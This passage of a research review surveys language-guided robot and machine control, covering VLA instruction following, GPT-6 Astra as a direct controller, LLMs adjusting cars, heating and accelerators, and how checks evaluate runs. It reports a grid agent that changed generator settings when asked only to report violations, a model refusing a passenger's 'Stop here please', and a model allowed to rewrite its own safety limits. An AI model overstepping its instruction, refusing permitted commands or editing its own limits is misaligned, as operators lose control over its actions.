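A correct explanation of what went wrong was only half as useful as a plain retry. It was also little better than advice to do the reverse, and the difference between the two was not significant for any single model. A neutral sentence telling the robot to follow the task did no such harm, so the extra length was not the cause. Using the same new seed for the corrections as for the plain retry made almost no difference.

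The online test was closer to how a robot might receive advice in use. A smaller VLM monitored the run and could add instructions every eight steps. The three general-purpose VLAs averaged 69.4% success without advice, 68.2% when the VLM added instructions only after detecting a failure, and 56.5% when it added one every eight steps. For the two models built for instruction following, the corresponding rates were 62.8%, 61.5% and 45.8%. Some of this advice may have been wrong, so the offline test is better evidence about the VLAs themselves.

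### One sentence for a whole recording

Park and colleagues trace the problem to the single sentence that usually accompanies each demonstration. The instruction remains "put the carrot on the plate" while the arm descends, closes its gripper and rises again. An unchanging sentence cannot account for these changes in movement, so the policy can learn them from the images and use the sentence only as a label for the task.

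To test this explanation, they kept the demonstrations and added new text. An LLM used existing annotations to write 272,662 sentences for 43,771 demonstrations, with each sentence describing the movement in one segment. They trained all five models on the new sentences and control versions on the original instructions.

They then checked whether the arm moved further in the direction named by a correction than it did under the opposite correction. It did so in 84% of cases after training on the new sentences and 53% in the controls, where chance is about 50%. The typical difference was 1.74 cm, compared with 0.15 cm in the controls. This is strong evidence that the training text matters, though the new sentences were both more detailed and better timed, and the experiment doesn't separate the two. (π0.7's richer prompts, which can name the current step, also give the policy more than a task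 label.)

Moving in the right direction did not reliably lead to success. Corrections now recovered 12.1% of failed runs, compared with 14.4% for a plain retry. Because a robot can often succeed on these tasks without the advice, Park and colleagues built SIMPLER-IN, a benchmark in which only the instruction specifies how to do the task correctly.

One of its tasks asks the robot to grasp a carrot by either the green or the orange end. Among successful runs, the models with the new training used the requested end 35% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if they ignored the request. When the instruction named the half of a towel on which to put a spoon, they chose the correct half in 44% of successful runs. In a third task, the robot had to reach a carrot from the open side of a barrier that its camera could not see. In every successful run, the robot went over the barrier instead.

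Most of the added sentences described directions of movement, and very few mentioned a part of an object or a side to approach from. The models had apparently learned what "left" and "down" mean for the arm, but not what "the green end" means. Training on more varied descriptions might fix this. Park and colleagues acknowledge that the barrier task is artificial, and all their tests used one simulated robot on short tasks. *FineVLA* (2026) tests real robots on more ordinary tasks, including pairs of instructions for the same scene, such as grasping a block "from above" or "from the right side", so an observer can easily see whether the words changed the grasp.

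### Purposes supplied by a teacher model

In *Act with Intent*, Lee, Mo and Han (2026) teach the policy to infer the purpose of each short stretch of movement, instead of adding sentences to the instruction. During training, a teacher VLM receives the instruction and about 1.6 seconds of a demonstration, and infers what that stretch achieves. The part of the policy that produces movements learns to reproduce the teacher's internal representation from the current image and instruction, then uses it to choose the action. The robot doesn't need the teacher after training.

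On four simulated tasks, this raised the average success of NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7 from 64.3% to 84.7%. Most of the gain came from one task, putting an eggplant in a basket, where success rose from 36% to 96%. The other three tasks improved by about seven percentage points on average. On a real robot, success rose from 62.0% to 68.7%. Replacing the inferred purpose with one from a different task cut simulated success from 84.5% to 45.2%, which shows that the purpose affects behaviour.

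The method depends heavily on the teacher. With Qwen3.5-9B as the teacher, the success rate was 54.5%, compared with 61.5% without a teacher. The policy also cannot detect during a run that it has inferred the wrong purpose, and it learns only from successful demonstrations.

The biggest limitation for someone giving instructions is that the policy infers its purpose again each time it chooses movements. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot accept corrections to that purpose. A model infers the finer intent from past demonstrations, so if every demonstrator held the carrot by the orange end, the method gives the user no new way to ask for the green end.

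## Can a general-purpose language model control a machine directly?

Until recently, a general-purpose language model in a robot usually did the planning and left the movement to other software. Google's SayCan (2022) used one to break down requests, such as cleaning up a spill, into steps chosen from a fixed set of skills the robot already had. Code as Policies (2022) had the model write a program that called ready-made functions for perception and movement. Williams (2026) explains in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* that language models at the time could not turn "pick up a rag" into movements of an arm. Vision-language-action models (VLAs) later learned such movements from demonstrations, though they often respond to the scene rather than the instruction.

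General-purpose models were still poor at controlling machines directly in the summer of 2026. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2026) cites tests published by Anthropic in July, in which models that issued movements themselves completed at most 5.5% of a set of simulated LIBERO tasks. Anthropic paused the simulator between calls to the model, so slow replies did not cause the failures. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and within weeks several groups were using it to control robot arms.

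### One movement per reply

The set-up used by Zhang and colleagues is typical. Each run repeats four steps:

1. The model receives the instruction, images from three cameras, and the position and angle of both grippers as numbers.
2. It replies with a target for one or both arms: a position in metres, an orientation in degrees, and how far to open the gripper, from 0 to 1.
3. Ordinary software with no learned parts rejects impossible targets, works out the joint movements for the others, and moves the arms.
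4. The model receives new images and a report of how far each gripper ended up from its target. It can reply up to 100 times.

The model has no robot-specific training and receives no depth measurements or object positions. It attaches a short note explaining each movement, but the explanation may not reflect what determined the choice.

In one run, Zhang and colleagues reversed the signs of the coordinates without telling Astra, which then sent the gripper the wrong way while reaching for scissors. When the wrist camera showed the edge of the table, Astra wrote that it had confused forward and back, and it lifted the scissors on its 19th reply. Only four of the eight runs with reversed signs succeeded, but none of the eight runs with upside-down images failed. The researchers had chosen layouts that Astra could already solve, and they did not give trained policies the same test. The runs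 show that Astra can correct itself during a task, but not whether it does so better than a VLA.

### First place with 22%

RoboDojo is a benchmark of 42 simulated tasks, in five groups, for two-armed robots. Zhang and colleagues ran Astra 50 times on each task, 2,100 runs in all, and compared it with the 40 trained policies on the public leaderboard. The table shows success rates for Astra, an earlier OpenAI model and two of the best policies.

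| Controller | Adapting to new scenes | Precision | Long tasks | Memory | Open-ended requests | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 30.5% | 4.0% | 8.3% | 38.7% | 31.0% | 22.5% |
| DM0.5 | 11.0% | 16.8% | 19.5% | 47.4% | 2.1% | 19.3% |
| GalaxeaVLA (G0.5) | 12.8% | 20.4% | 32.3% | 7.3% | 1.6% | 14.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 0.9% |

Astra also had the highest score when partial progress counted, with 28.97 out of 100 against 24.90 for DM0.5. The gap between Astra and GPT-5.5 is much more striking than Astra's lead over the policies, because both language models used the same interface. A third language model, DeepSeek-Flash, scored 1.9% in a smaller test. Not all large language models therefore have this ability, and these rates could soon be outdated.

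First place depends on how the benchmark weights its groups. DM0.5 did better than Astra on three of the five groups, and without the open-ended group it would lead 23.7% to 20.4%. The language models also received a description of each task and how it is scored, but the trained policies did not. Part of Astra's advantage may come from that description rather than from the instruction.

The results for individual tasks are more informative. In one task, the robot must pick up a named object from among several, which requires little skill beyond grasping. Astra succeeded in 84% of runs, compared with 28% for the best of the four leading policies. In a mahjong task, Astra could select the tile that matched an opponent's play but never completed the task, while GalaxeaVLA completed it 90% of the time. Yao, Zou and colleagues (2026) report a similar pattern in *Profiling a Frontier Agent with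 EBench*, where Astra led on short tasks but did worse than trained policies on long tasks and on those requiring precise contact with objects.

### Damage on real robots

Zhang and colleagues stopped their real-robot trials because Astra repeatedly issued physically unreasonable or unsafe movements. Some of these movements damaged equipment, but nobody was hurt. They do not say what the movements were or what broke. They kept records of 33 trials on 12 tasks, and one trial, in which the task was stacking bowls, fully succeeded. Because they stopped the trials early, 1 in 33 is not a reliable estimate of Astra's success rate.

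Zhou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control*, are more specific. They gave Astra five tasks on a real two-armed robot, with five attempts at each:

| Task | No demonstration | One demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Put a block in a bowl | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Grasp a mango beside a peach | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Insert a block into a close-fitting cup | 2 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
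| Transfer a cup's contents to a drawer | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Swap the fruit and vegetables on a shelf | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

In one attempt at the last task, the robot knocked over the shelf. In others, it turned its wrist inward until the joint reached its limit, or lowered the gripper into the peach on its way to the mango. The software could reject movements the joints could not make, but did not check for collisions. Keeping the shelf upright was an unstated condition, and the outcome alone does not show whether Astra ignored that condition or misjudged the clearance.

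### Is understanding really the strong point?

Nearly all of these studies conclude that Astra understands instructions well and carries them out badly. They usually base this on high scores on language tasks and low scores on movement tasks, but the movement tasks may be harder for any controller.

Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) provide a better comparison in *Frontier LLMs Enter the World of Robotics*. They tested four language models on the RoboColiseum benchmark, using its original instructions without task-specific advice, and compared the results with those of trained policies. The scores are out of 100 and include partial credit.

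| Controller | Instruction following | General manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.4 | 45.9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 96.6 | 46.7 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 95.5 | 40.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 85.9 | 38.8 |
| Paimon (trained policy) | 89.6 | 66.1 |
| DM0.5 (trained policy) | 84.4 | 63.7 |

If manipulation were just the harder test, everyone's score would fall by a similar amount. Paimon's falls by 23 points and Astra's by 53, and the order of the two reverses. This is good evidence that the language models have a particular weakness in movement, and that it isn't confined to Astra. (Argon ran with a lower reasoning setting than the other three, so its lower scores may partly reflect that.)

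In the figures from Zhou and colleagues, which cover 164 tasks from five benchmarks, Astra succeeded in 73% of runs on tasks that require understanding and 36% on tasks that require precision. These rates are not directly comparable, because many tasks count towards both and the mix of benchmarks differs. Nearly half of the precision runs used a humanoid with many-jointed hands, which Astra controlled badly, and none of the understanding runs did. Leaving that benchmark out raises precision to 51% and narrows the gap from 37 to 22 percentage points. Success is still higher on understanding tasks in each of the other four benchmarks, by between 14 and 29 points.

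*LLM4Robot-Bench* (Yu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) instead kept the requests simple and made the physical work harder. It used 16 household tasks, each attempted three times on a real robot and three times in a matching simulation. The real robot succeeded in 12 of 15 runs on the easiest level, which includes hanging up a hat. It succeeded in 10 of 21 on the second level, where it had to control force while holding on, as when pulling out a drawer. It failed all 12 runs on the third, where it had to let go and regrip partway through, as when unscrewing a bottle cap. The simulated results were almost the same. Misunderstanding is unlikely to explain the failures, because "unscrew the cap" is no harder to understand than "hang up the hat". With only 12 runs on the third level, the true success rate there could be as high as 20%.

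Navigation tasks can combine difficult language with simple movements. In *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies*, the Galbot Team (2026) had Astra follow written directions through simulated buildings using one forward-facing camera. Astra only had to choose steps of 25 centimetres and turns of 30 degrees, and to stop within three metres of the goal. It succeeded in 46 of 50 runs on one set of directions and 39 of 50 on another, while LightNav-0, a model trained for navigation, succeeded in 36 and 29. When given only the name of an object to find, Astra succeeded in 41 of 50 runs in one set of buildings and 28 of 50 in the other, but often after long detours.

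The least reliable support comes from a pilot by Macesanu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VICTR*. They report that Astra always identified the right objects and their roles in 20 attempts at two tasks on a real robot, but this was an impression they did not measure. One task, putting a square on a peg, left little room for misunderstanding. Astra succeeded in two of ten attempts at that task and in none of ten attempts at the other, sorting items into containers.

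### Mistakes that are neither

Some results count against near-perfect understanding. When Huang and colleagues reworded the instructions without changing their meaning, Astra's score for instruction following fell by 13 points, and Opus 5.5's fell by at least as much. These losses are smaller than many of those in VLAs, but a controller that fully understood the request should lose nothing. In one of Zhou and colleagues' simulated tasks, Astra had to fetch a bowl from the top layer of a cabinet, meaning the top drawer, but it took one from the top of the cabinet. A written list of steps corrected this error.

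Other failures come from choosing a method that can't work, not from misunderstanding the instruction or moving inaccurately. Told to transfer a cup's contents to a drawer, Astra sometimes kept trying to grasp the objects inside the cup, where the gripper couldn't reach them, instead of tipping the cup. Huang and colleagues attribute most of the manipulation failures in their recorded runs to a similar cause, a poor understanding of how particular objects can be held and used.

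Zhou and colleagues built 36 simulated scenes to test this kind of planning, with familiar objects and plain instructions, such as passing a long bar through a narrow opening. Astra succeeded in 4 scenes without a demonstration and in 18 with one. The demonstration changed neither the arm nor the interface, so Astra must have failed many of the scenes originally because it chose the wrong movements, not because it couldn't make the right ones.

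Demonstrations do not always help. Zhang and colleagues gave Astra one demonstration from a different layout of the same task. Across 340 matched runs, success fell from 22.9% to 17.9% when the demonstration consisted of images and gripper positions, and to 12.9% when it was a written description. Zhou and colleagues saw success rise from 64% to 86% on five LIBERO tasks when they combined images, positions and text. The studies used different tasks and forms of demonstration, and it is unclear from either study which difference mattered. A demonstration could plausibly lower success if the model copies positions from a scene where the objects were elsewhere.

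The evidence therefore supports the claim that general-purpose language models are much better at working out which object and result a person means than at bringing that result about. A large share of the execution failures seem to occur in planning the movement rather than making it. Most of the benchmarks also state the request in full, so a high score is weak evidence of how well the models handle what a short instruction leaves out.

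### Better senses and a chance to practise

Part of the weakness comes from the interface. A model that receives only flat images and sends one target at a time can't easily pour at a steady rate or detect that a plug has caught on the edge of a socket. On four difficult tasks, Zhou and colleagues raised Astra's success rate from 47.5% to 60% by supplying the cameras' positions and optical properties, and to 67.5% by supplying a map of exact distances. On five tasks that depend on touch, Astra succeeded in 14% of runs with images alone and 50% when it also received the contact forces as written numbers. Pictures from the touch sensors raised the success rate only to 30%.

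Astra can also produce fast, precise movement if it writes a program first. Zhang and colleagues asked it to play a simulated piano with two robot hands. Astra wrote code that set 45 joint positions every 0.05 seconds, then tested and revised it, as LLMs do when they write reward functions. After 33 attempts at "Twinkle, Twinkle, Little Star", it scored 0.90 out of 1 for playing the right notes at the right times, slightly above a controller trained by reinforcement learning (0.89). On an excerpt from a Chopin nocturne, it reached 0.60 after 150 attempts. Astra needed to practise in a simulator that gave feedback on every note, and no equivalent is available for a task in an unfamiliar kitchen.

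### Pairing the model with a robot policy

If language models are good at choosing the goal and VLAs are good at the movement, combining them is an obvious step. In the Galbot Team's experiments, π0.5 proposed the next 50 small movements, and Astra either let the first few run or replaced them with its own correction.

On ten RoboDojo tasks with five runs each, the pair succeeded in 24 of 50 runs (48%) and Astra alone in 13 (26%). Published results for π0.5 alone imply a success rate of about 16% on the same mixture of tasks. Within the pair, Astra supplied only 14% of the movements. The pair did far better than Astra alone at folding clothes and building a tower, but worse at sorting objects by a spoken-style description, so the policy's proposals sometimes hindered Astra. The 48% is not comparable with the 22% for the whole benchmark, because the team deliberately chose mostly tasks on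 which π0.5 had done badly.

Whether the policy helps depends on what it has learned. The table shows the number of successful runs on two other sets of simulated tasks and on a subset of the second set.

| Tasks | π0.5 alone | Astra alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboLab, mostly picking and placing | 18 of 50 | 49 of 50 | 46 of 50 |
| RoboCasa, all 15 tasks | 17 of 75 | 25 of 75 | 29 of 75 |
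| RoboCasa, combinations new to π0.5 | 1 of 25 | 14 of 25 | 9 of 25 |

In the RoboCasa runs, Astra could also rewrite the instruction as a smaller goal for π0.5, and it did so in 66 of 75 runs. Astra could then watch the result and try another sentence, whereas the rewording methods run only once, before the robot moves. The overall difference between Astra alone and Astra with π0.5 could easily be chance, and using Astra can also do harm. When the task was to set up a mug at a coffee machine, π0.5 alone succeeded in three of five runs, while neither version with Astra succeeded in any. In separate tests with robot hands, Astra reported that an egg was upright when it was lying on its side.

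### Minutes of thought for seconds of movement

Nearly all the simulated results depend on pausing the simulation while the model responds. In the Galbot Team's most extreme case, Astra had to specify the whole-body motion of a walking humanoid. It made 250 calls averaging 39.86 seconds each, about two and three quarter hours in total, to produce 30 seconds of movement. None of its five attempts reached the goal. On tabletop tasks, Zhou and colleagues measured an average of 7.8 minutes per run on LIBERO-Plus, roughly nine times as long as a family of VLAs took, and 28 minutes on RoboDojo. Some real-robot runs lasted about 20 minutes.

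Every call also includes much of the run's history, so the amount of text and image data grows quickly. Working alone, Astra used 1.13 billion tokens (the small units that models read and write) on the Galbot Team's 50 RoboDojo runs, or about 23 million per run. About 98% of these were earlier input that the system had stored and reused, which providers usually charge less for. Working with π0.5 cut the total by 45%, but Astra still had to review π0.5's movements. On RoboCasa, the pair made more calls than Astra did alone.

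Roboticists disagree about how much this matters in the long run. Chong Zhang, a doctoral student at ETH Zurich, told Williams that one large model could plausibly handle both reasoning and movement. Zeyu Shen of Princeton expects robots to keep a small model of their own, because Astra reacts too slowly to sudden changes, is too large to run on board, and would leave the robot without a controller if its internet connection failed.

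## Do instructions work for buildings, vehicles and scientific machines?

Cars, heating systems and particle accelerators usually have a working controller before anyone adds a language model. The model can then change a few settings, such as a target speed or temperature, and leave the rapid corrections to the existing controller. A robot arm, by contrast, has no ready-made routine for reaching a bowl, so a trained policy or language model has to produce every movement. Engineers working on cars, heating systems and accelerators also have exact measures of performance, but they still have to decide what "smooth", "comfortable" or "stable" means in numbers.

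### Putting numbers on "quickly"

Suppose someone tells a motorised trolley to "move forward one metre, quickly, without running past the mark". A simple controller pushes in proportion to the distance left, and friction holds the trolley back:

acceleration = K × (distance left) − 2 × (speed)

K is the gain, and the units are metres and seconds. Three standard measures describe how well the controller works:

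- Overshoot is how far the trolley runs past the mark, usually as a percentage of the requested change. On a one-metre move, each centimetre is 1%.
- Settling time is how long the trolley takes to come within a small band around the mark and stay there. The band here is 2 cm either side.
- Phase margin is the extra lag that would bring the feedback loop to the edge of growing oscillations, in degrees of one full cycle. A large margin also protects against differences between the engineer's equations and the real machine.

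For K above 1, the overshoot in metres is e^(−π/√(K − 1)), so K = 2 gives e^(−π) ≈ 0.043.

| Gain K | Overshoot | Settling time | Phase margin | Delay that the loop can tolerate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 5.8 s | 76° | 2.7 s |
| 2 | 4.3 cm | 4.2 s | 66° | 1.3 s |
| 4 | 16.3 cm | 4.0 s | 52° | 0.6 s |

Taken strictly, the instruction requires K = 1, the highest gain with no overshoot. If the person would accept 5 cm of overshoot, K = 2 settles 1.6 seconds sooner. Raising K to 4 saves only another 0.2 seconds and nearly quadruples the overshoot.

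The last column shows why a language model is better suited to choosing K than to making the corrections itself. If each correction arrived 1.5 seconds late, the trolley would swing more and more widely at K = 2 or K = 4, but a delay in choosing K does not make the swings grow.

*ControlAgent* (Guo, Keivan and colleagues, 2024) uses language models to design controllers. The user supplies an equation for the machine, a maximum settling time and a minimum phase margin. The language model proposes design values, and a separate program calculates the gains and tests the result. If the design fails, the model receives its earlier attempts and a note on what fell short. In one example, the third design met the user's requirements, with a settling time under 0.3 seconds and a phase margin above 70°.

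Guo and colleagues report that ControlAgent outperformed other LLM methods and conventional design toolboxes on 500 design tasks. All of these tests were calculations, with no physical machine involved. The user had also done the hardest part of the translation by stating the requirements as numbers.

### Requests about driving style

*LLM4AD* (2024) describes Talk2Drive, a system that people commanded with everyday remarks such as "You are driving too conservatively" or "I feel a bit motion-sick right now". GPT-4 received the transcribed words, the traffic and weather, the speed limit and the person's earlier feedback. It returned a target speed and two settings for how far ahead along its path the car aims when steering. Ordinary driving software then controlled the car.

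Seven people tried Talk2Drive in a real Lexus, on a test track's highway and intersection and in a stadium car park. They also tried a system that responded to keywords such as "accelerate" and "left", and did not know which system they were using. They could take over whenever they were dissatisfied with the driving. Takeover rates ranged from 7% to 77% with keywords and from 0% to 31% with Talk2Drive. In all nine combinations of place and command directness, the rate with Talk2Drive was less than half the rate with keywords.

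*On-Board Vision-Language Models for Personalized Autonomous Vehicle Motion Control* (Cui, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes a successor that runs a smaller model inside the car. The system sets three gains for the speed controller, which respond to the current speed error, its accumulated total and its rate of change. It also sets three weights for steering, which balance staying on the path against smooth control. Seven people again took part without knowing which system was driving, and made two trips for each instruction.

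| Type of instruction | Takeovers, default settings | Takeovers, settings from the model |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 19.4% | 5.6% |
| Moderately direct | 12.1% | 6.1% |
| Indirect | 36.1% | 8.3% |

These percentages correspond to 24 takeovers in 105 trips with the default settings and 7 in 105 with the model. The drop from four takeovers to two for moderately direct instructions could easily be chance. The baseline was also easier to beat than Talk2Drive's, because the default controller did not use the instructions at all.

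Takeovers are still unusually good evidence about intended behaviour, because the person who gave the instruction rejects the trajectory as it happens. They also show how much people differ. In a Talk2Drive test with three drivers, giving GPT-4 each driver's earlier feedback cut their takeover rates from 14%, 23% and 29% to 7%, 8% and 18%, respectively.

### What the driving scores missed

The calculated scores in these studies are less convincing than the takeovers. Cui and colleagues measured "command alignment" by checking whether the model's settings fell within ranges that experts considered suitable for the command. The new system scored between 90 and 96 out of 100, but the fixed default settings scored between 88 and 92, so a system could ignore every command and lose only a few points.

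Talk2Drive's driving score had a worse flaw. One of its components was time to collision, the gap to another vehicle divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. A car 10 metres away and approaching at 5 metres per second is two seconds from a collision. The researchers treated 1.5 seconds as the minimum safe value. In left turns where the car was not supposed to yield, Talk2Drive's time to collision averaged between 0.89 and 1.04 seconds, compared with 1.14 seconds for human drivers. Yet Talk2Drive received the higher driving score, about 60 against 56. The safety component is zero for any time below 1.5 seconds, so Talk2Drive's shorter times did not lower its score, and its gentler acceleration raised it.

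Exact measurement also doesn't help if it measures the wrong quantity. In *Enhancing Autonomous Driving Systems with On-Board Deployed Large Language Models*, Baumann, Hu and colleagues (2025) gave a simulated one-tenth-scale car the instruction "Reduce jerkyness!" and measured its average acceleration. Jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes, so a car that brakes steadily has no jerk but still scores badly on this measure, while a parked car scores perfectly.

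In one driving system, a language model adjusts a model predictive controller, which repeatedly replans a short stretch ahead. A fine-tuned seven-billion-parameter model reduced the acceleration measure from 1.5 to 1.1 m/s². After the model was compressed to run fast enough on the car's own computer, it gave no improvement.

The average improvement across four instructions was much larger, at 52% before compression and 47% after, but much of it came from instructions that the default controller could not receive. For example, when the instruction was to reverse at one metre per second, the default controller kept driving forward and was off by 4.6 metres per second. Baumann and colleagues calculated these figures in simulation. They also drove the physical car, but gave only examples of its behaviour.

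### Comfort in a real office

Occupants can tell a heating system whether they are comfortable, so its designers don't have to guess a penalty like c in the thermostat example. *Office-in-the-Loop* (Sawada, Mizuno and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a working office. A generative model chose the temperature settings using sensor readings, past data and workers' comments on how warm or cold they felt. Compared with the office's baseline operation, energy use fell by up to 47.92% and comfort improved by up to 26.36%.

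*Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems* (2026), a review, reports that the trial involved 30 workers and lasted about seven and a half weeks. Most of the other systems it covers have run only in simulation. One of these, for a hospital, saved 1.9%.

The comfort figure is harder to interpret than the energy figure. *ThermoLLM* (2026) describes it as a 26.3% fall in dissatisfaction, which is different from a 26.3% rise in satisfaction. If 80% of the workers had been satisfied at first, that fall would raise the satisfied share to only about 85%.

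Sawada and colleagues cite an earlier trial in another real office, where model predictive control without a language model cut energy use for heating and cooling by 40% over two months. The buildings differ, so this doesn't show which method is better, but it suggests that much of the language model's saving could come from replacing routine operation with any careful optimisation. The language model's advantage may be convenience, because conventional predictive control needs a model fitted to each room, which is expensive across a whole building.

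### Tuning a particle beam

Particle accelerator operators often know the exact result they want, which leaves little for a language model to interpret. In *Large Language Models for Human-Machine Collaborative Particle Accelerator Tuning through Natural Language*, Kaiser, Eichler and Lauscher (2024) tested whether a language model could reach a numerical target in a simulation of ARES, an accelerator in Hamburg. They asked the model to help optimise "the horizontal and vertical position and size of an electron beam" and gave it the four target values in millimetres. The model set five magnets, received the resulting position and size, and tried again, up to 50 times.

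Another version of the prompt did not mention an accelerator. It gave the model five inputs, labelled only Q1, Q2, CV, Q3 and CH, and one number to minimise, the sum of the four errors. Kaiser and colleagues tested 14 language models, with nine runs for each combination of model and prompt. The table compares GPT-4 Turbo with two standard methods. One is Bayesian optimisation, which uses a statistical model of earlier trials to choose each new one. The other is a neural network trained by reinforcement learning for this kind of tuning.

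| Method | Average final error (micrometres) |
|---|---|
| No tuning | 1,967 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, told about the accelerator | 2,647 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, also told how the magnets work | 2,184 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, also asked to reason first | 1,337 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, given only numbers to minimise | 962 |
| Bayesian optimisation | 100 |
| Network trained by reinforcement learning | 16 |

GPT-4 Turbo did best when the prompt did not reveal that the task was tuning an accelerator, and with a plain description it made the beam worse. Another model, Mixtral 8x7B, did better with the description. These models are more than two years old, and stronger models tended to do better in the experiment, so current ones would probably come closer to the target. Even so, the *Report on the Advanced Linear Collider Study Group (ALEGRO) Workshop 2026* (2026) still lists Bayesian optimisation as the most common machine-learning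 method for accelerators, with language models only beginning to be used in control rooms.

One of them has run an experiment on a real machine, the Advanced Light Source in California, a ring-shaped accelerator that produces X-rays for dozens of experiments at once. In *Agentic Artificial Intelligence for Multistage Physics Experiments at a Large-Scale User Facility*, Hellert, Bertwistle and colleagues (2025) asked for a script that "moves each ID from maximum to minimum gap and back". An ID, or insertion device, is a set of magnets whose gap affects both the electron beam and the X-rays. The request also specified 30 positions, a five-second wait at each, and five measurements of the beam's height.

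The system turned this into a plan, found the right control channels among about 10,000, looked up each device's range over the previous three days, and wrote and ran the code. The measurements showed no significant difference between opening and closing the gaps, as the physicists expected. Preparation took a few minutes instead of the several hours an expert would typically need. The demonstration shows that the system can do the job, but one example is not enough to establish a success rate. The request also needed little interpretation, because the physicist had specified nearly everything. Limiting each gap to its recent range also kept the sweep within settings the machine had just used.

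### Limits outside the language model

The Advanced Light Source also had a person approve every command that changed the machine. Ordinary software can enforce numerical limits too. Talk2Drive rejected target speeds above the speed limit and lane changes to the left when the car was already in the leftmost lane. There is no similarly simple rule for keeping a household robot from knocking things over.

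These limits protect only what they measure, and only if the language model cannot change them. Talk2Drive's checks did not keep the time to collision above 1.5 seconds. Baumann and colleagues rely on their predictive controller to enforce limits on speed, steering and distance from the track's edge, but they also let the language model adjust those limits. When someone told the car to reverse, the model set both the minimum and maximum speed to −1 metre per second. The car couldn't have reversed otherwise, but if the model had misheard the instruction, the speed limit would have enforced the mistake. (A limit can be too cautious as well. The researchers behind *RobotxR1* (2025) deliberately made a small car weave, partly by setting a one-metre safety margin on a narrow track, before telling it to "Drive smoothly at 2m/s".)

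A limit also can't replace a missing command. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (Feakins, Habli and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of Talk2Drive's software on a computer, without a car, using 30 spoken commands for each of four language models. GPT-3.5 Turbo refused "Stop here please", while the other three gave a stop command. When the speech recogniser returned no words for "Slow down and move to the right lane", Claude Opus 4.5 chose a lane change to the left.

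Speed was another problem. GPT-5.2 took 3.1 seconds on average from speech to command, and a car at 50 km/h travels 43 metres in that time. Gemini 3 Flash once took 105 seconds. Feakins and colleagues present these as possible failures and don't estimate how often they would happen. The Talk2Drive researchers agree that a language model in the cloud is too slow for emergencies, and leave emergency braking to the car's own controllers. However, a passenger's request to stop still goes through the language model.

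Power grids have some of the clearest numerical limits. In GridDebugAgent, a system described in *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026), voltage must stay between 0.95 and 1.05 times its nominal value, and no line may carry more than 100% of its rated load. So far the system has worked only in a simulator. *Grid-Agent* (2025) pairs a language model with numerical solvers for similar repairs and presents the system as exploratory.

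In GridDebugAgent's worked example, the operator's instruction was "Disconnect line 2-3 and report any voltage violations or overloads." The language model disconnected the line, and a calculation showed voltages of 1.07 and 1.09 at two points. Although the operator had asked it only to report violations, not correct them, the model then lowered the generator settings, repeated the calculation and found no violations.

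## How can we tell whether a controller did what was asked?

GridDebugAgent's run would pass any check on the grid's voltages, even though it did more than the operator asked. Every check covers only some features of a run, so a pass means little if the person cared about something the check doesn't cover.

### What each kind of check can miss

| Check | How it works | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
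| Coded test of the final state | Software reads positions at the end, such as whether the bowl is on the shelf | Damage along the way, and how close a failed run came |
| Physical measure over the whole run | Software averages a quantity such as heading error or acceleration | Whether the robot did the task at all |
| Robustness score | Software calculates the margin by which a run satisfies or violates a logical formula | Anything the formula leaves out |
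| Human raters | People watch the run and score it | Forces, events off camera, and what the speaker meant if the rater is someone else |
| Model judge | A VLM scores images or video | Failures that look like success, such as opening the wrong drawer |

Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Binary Success* that a coded test of success gives the same zero to a robot that never moves and to one that completes 90% of the task. Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RoboColosseum*, therefore also recorded the share of a task's criteria that each run met. When the task was to close a laptop, a VLA called MolmoAct2 nearly closed the lid in 24 of 25 runs but finished the job in only seven (28%). On average, it met 80% of the criteria. That average is more useful to an engineer because it shows that the problem lies in the last few centimetres, but the success rate matters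 more to someone who wants the laptop shut.

### A robustness score for one short run

A run either satisfies a temporal logic formula or it doesn't, but in signal temporal logic (STL) it also has a robustness score, which measures how far it is from the boundary. Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs (2026), in *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control*, give the rules:

- A single limit scores its margin at each moment, which is positive inside the limit and negative outside it.
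- "Not" reverses the sign.
- "And" takes the smaller of two scores, and "or" takes the larger.
- "Always" (G) takes the smallest score over the period.
- "Eventually" (F) takes the largest.

Suppose someone tells a robot to "get to the door within four seconds and keep away from the vase". Software picks limits of 0.4 metres for the door and 0.5 metres for the vase:

F₀₋₄ (distance to door ≤ 0.4) ∧ G₀₋₄ (distance to vase ≥ 0.5)

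| Time | 0 s | 1 s | 2 s | 3 s | 4 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to door (m) | 2.0 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Door margin (0.4 − distance) | −1.6 | −1.0 | −0.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Distance to vase (m) | 1.5 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Vase margin (distance − 0.5) | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

The "eventually" part scores 0.3, the largest door margin, and the "always" part scores 0.1, the smallest vase margin. The whole formula scores the smaller of the two, 0.1, so the robot satisfied it with 10 centimetres to spare. If the robot had passed 0.3 metres from the vase, the score would have been −0.2.

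The score depends on a single moment, so a robot that stayed 0.6 metres from the vase for the whole trip would also score 0.1. A robot could also come closer between two readings without lowering its score. The choice of units can affect the score too. If the formula also limited speed, the score would be the smaller of a distance and a speed, and switching from metres to centimetres could change which one is smaller.

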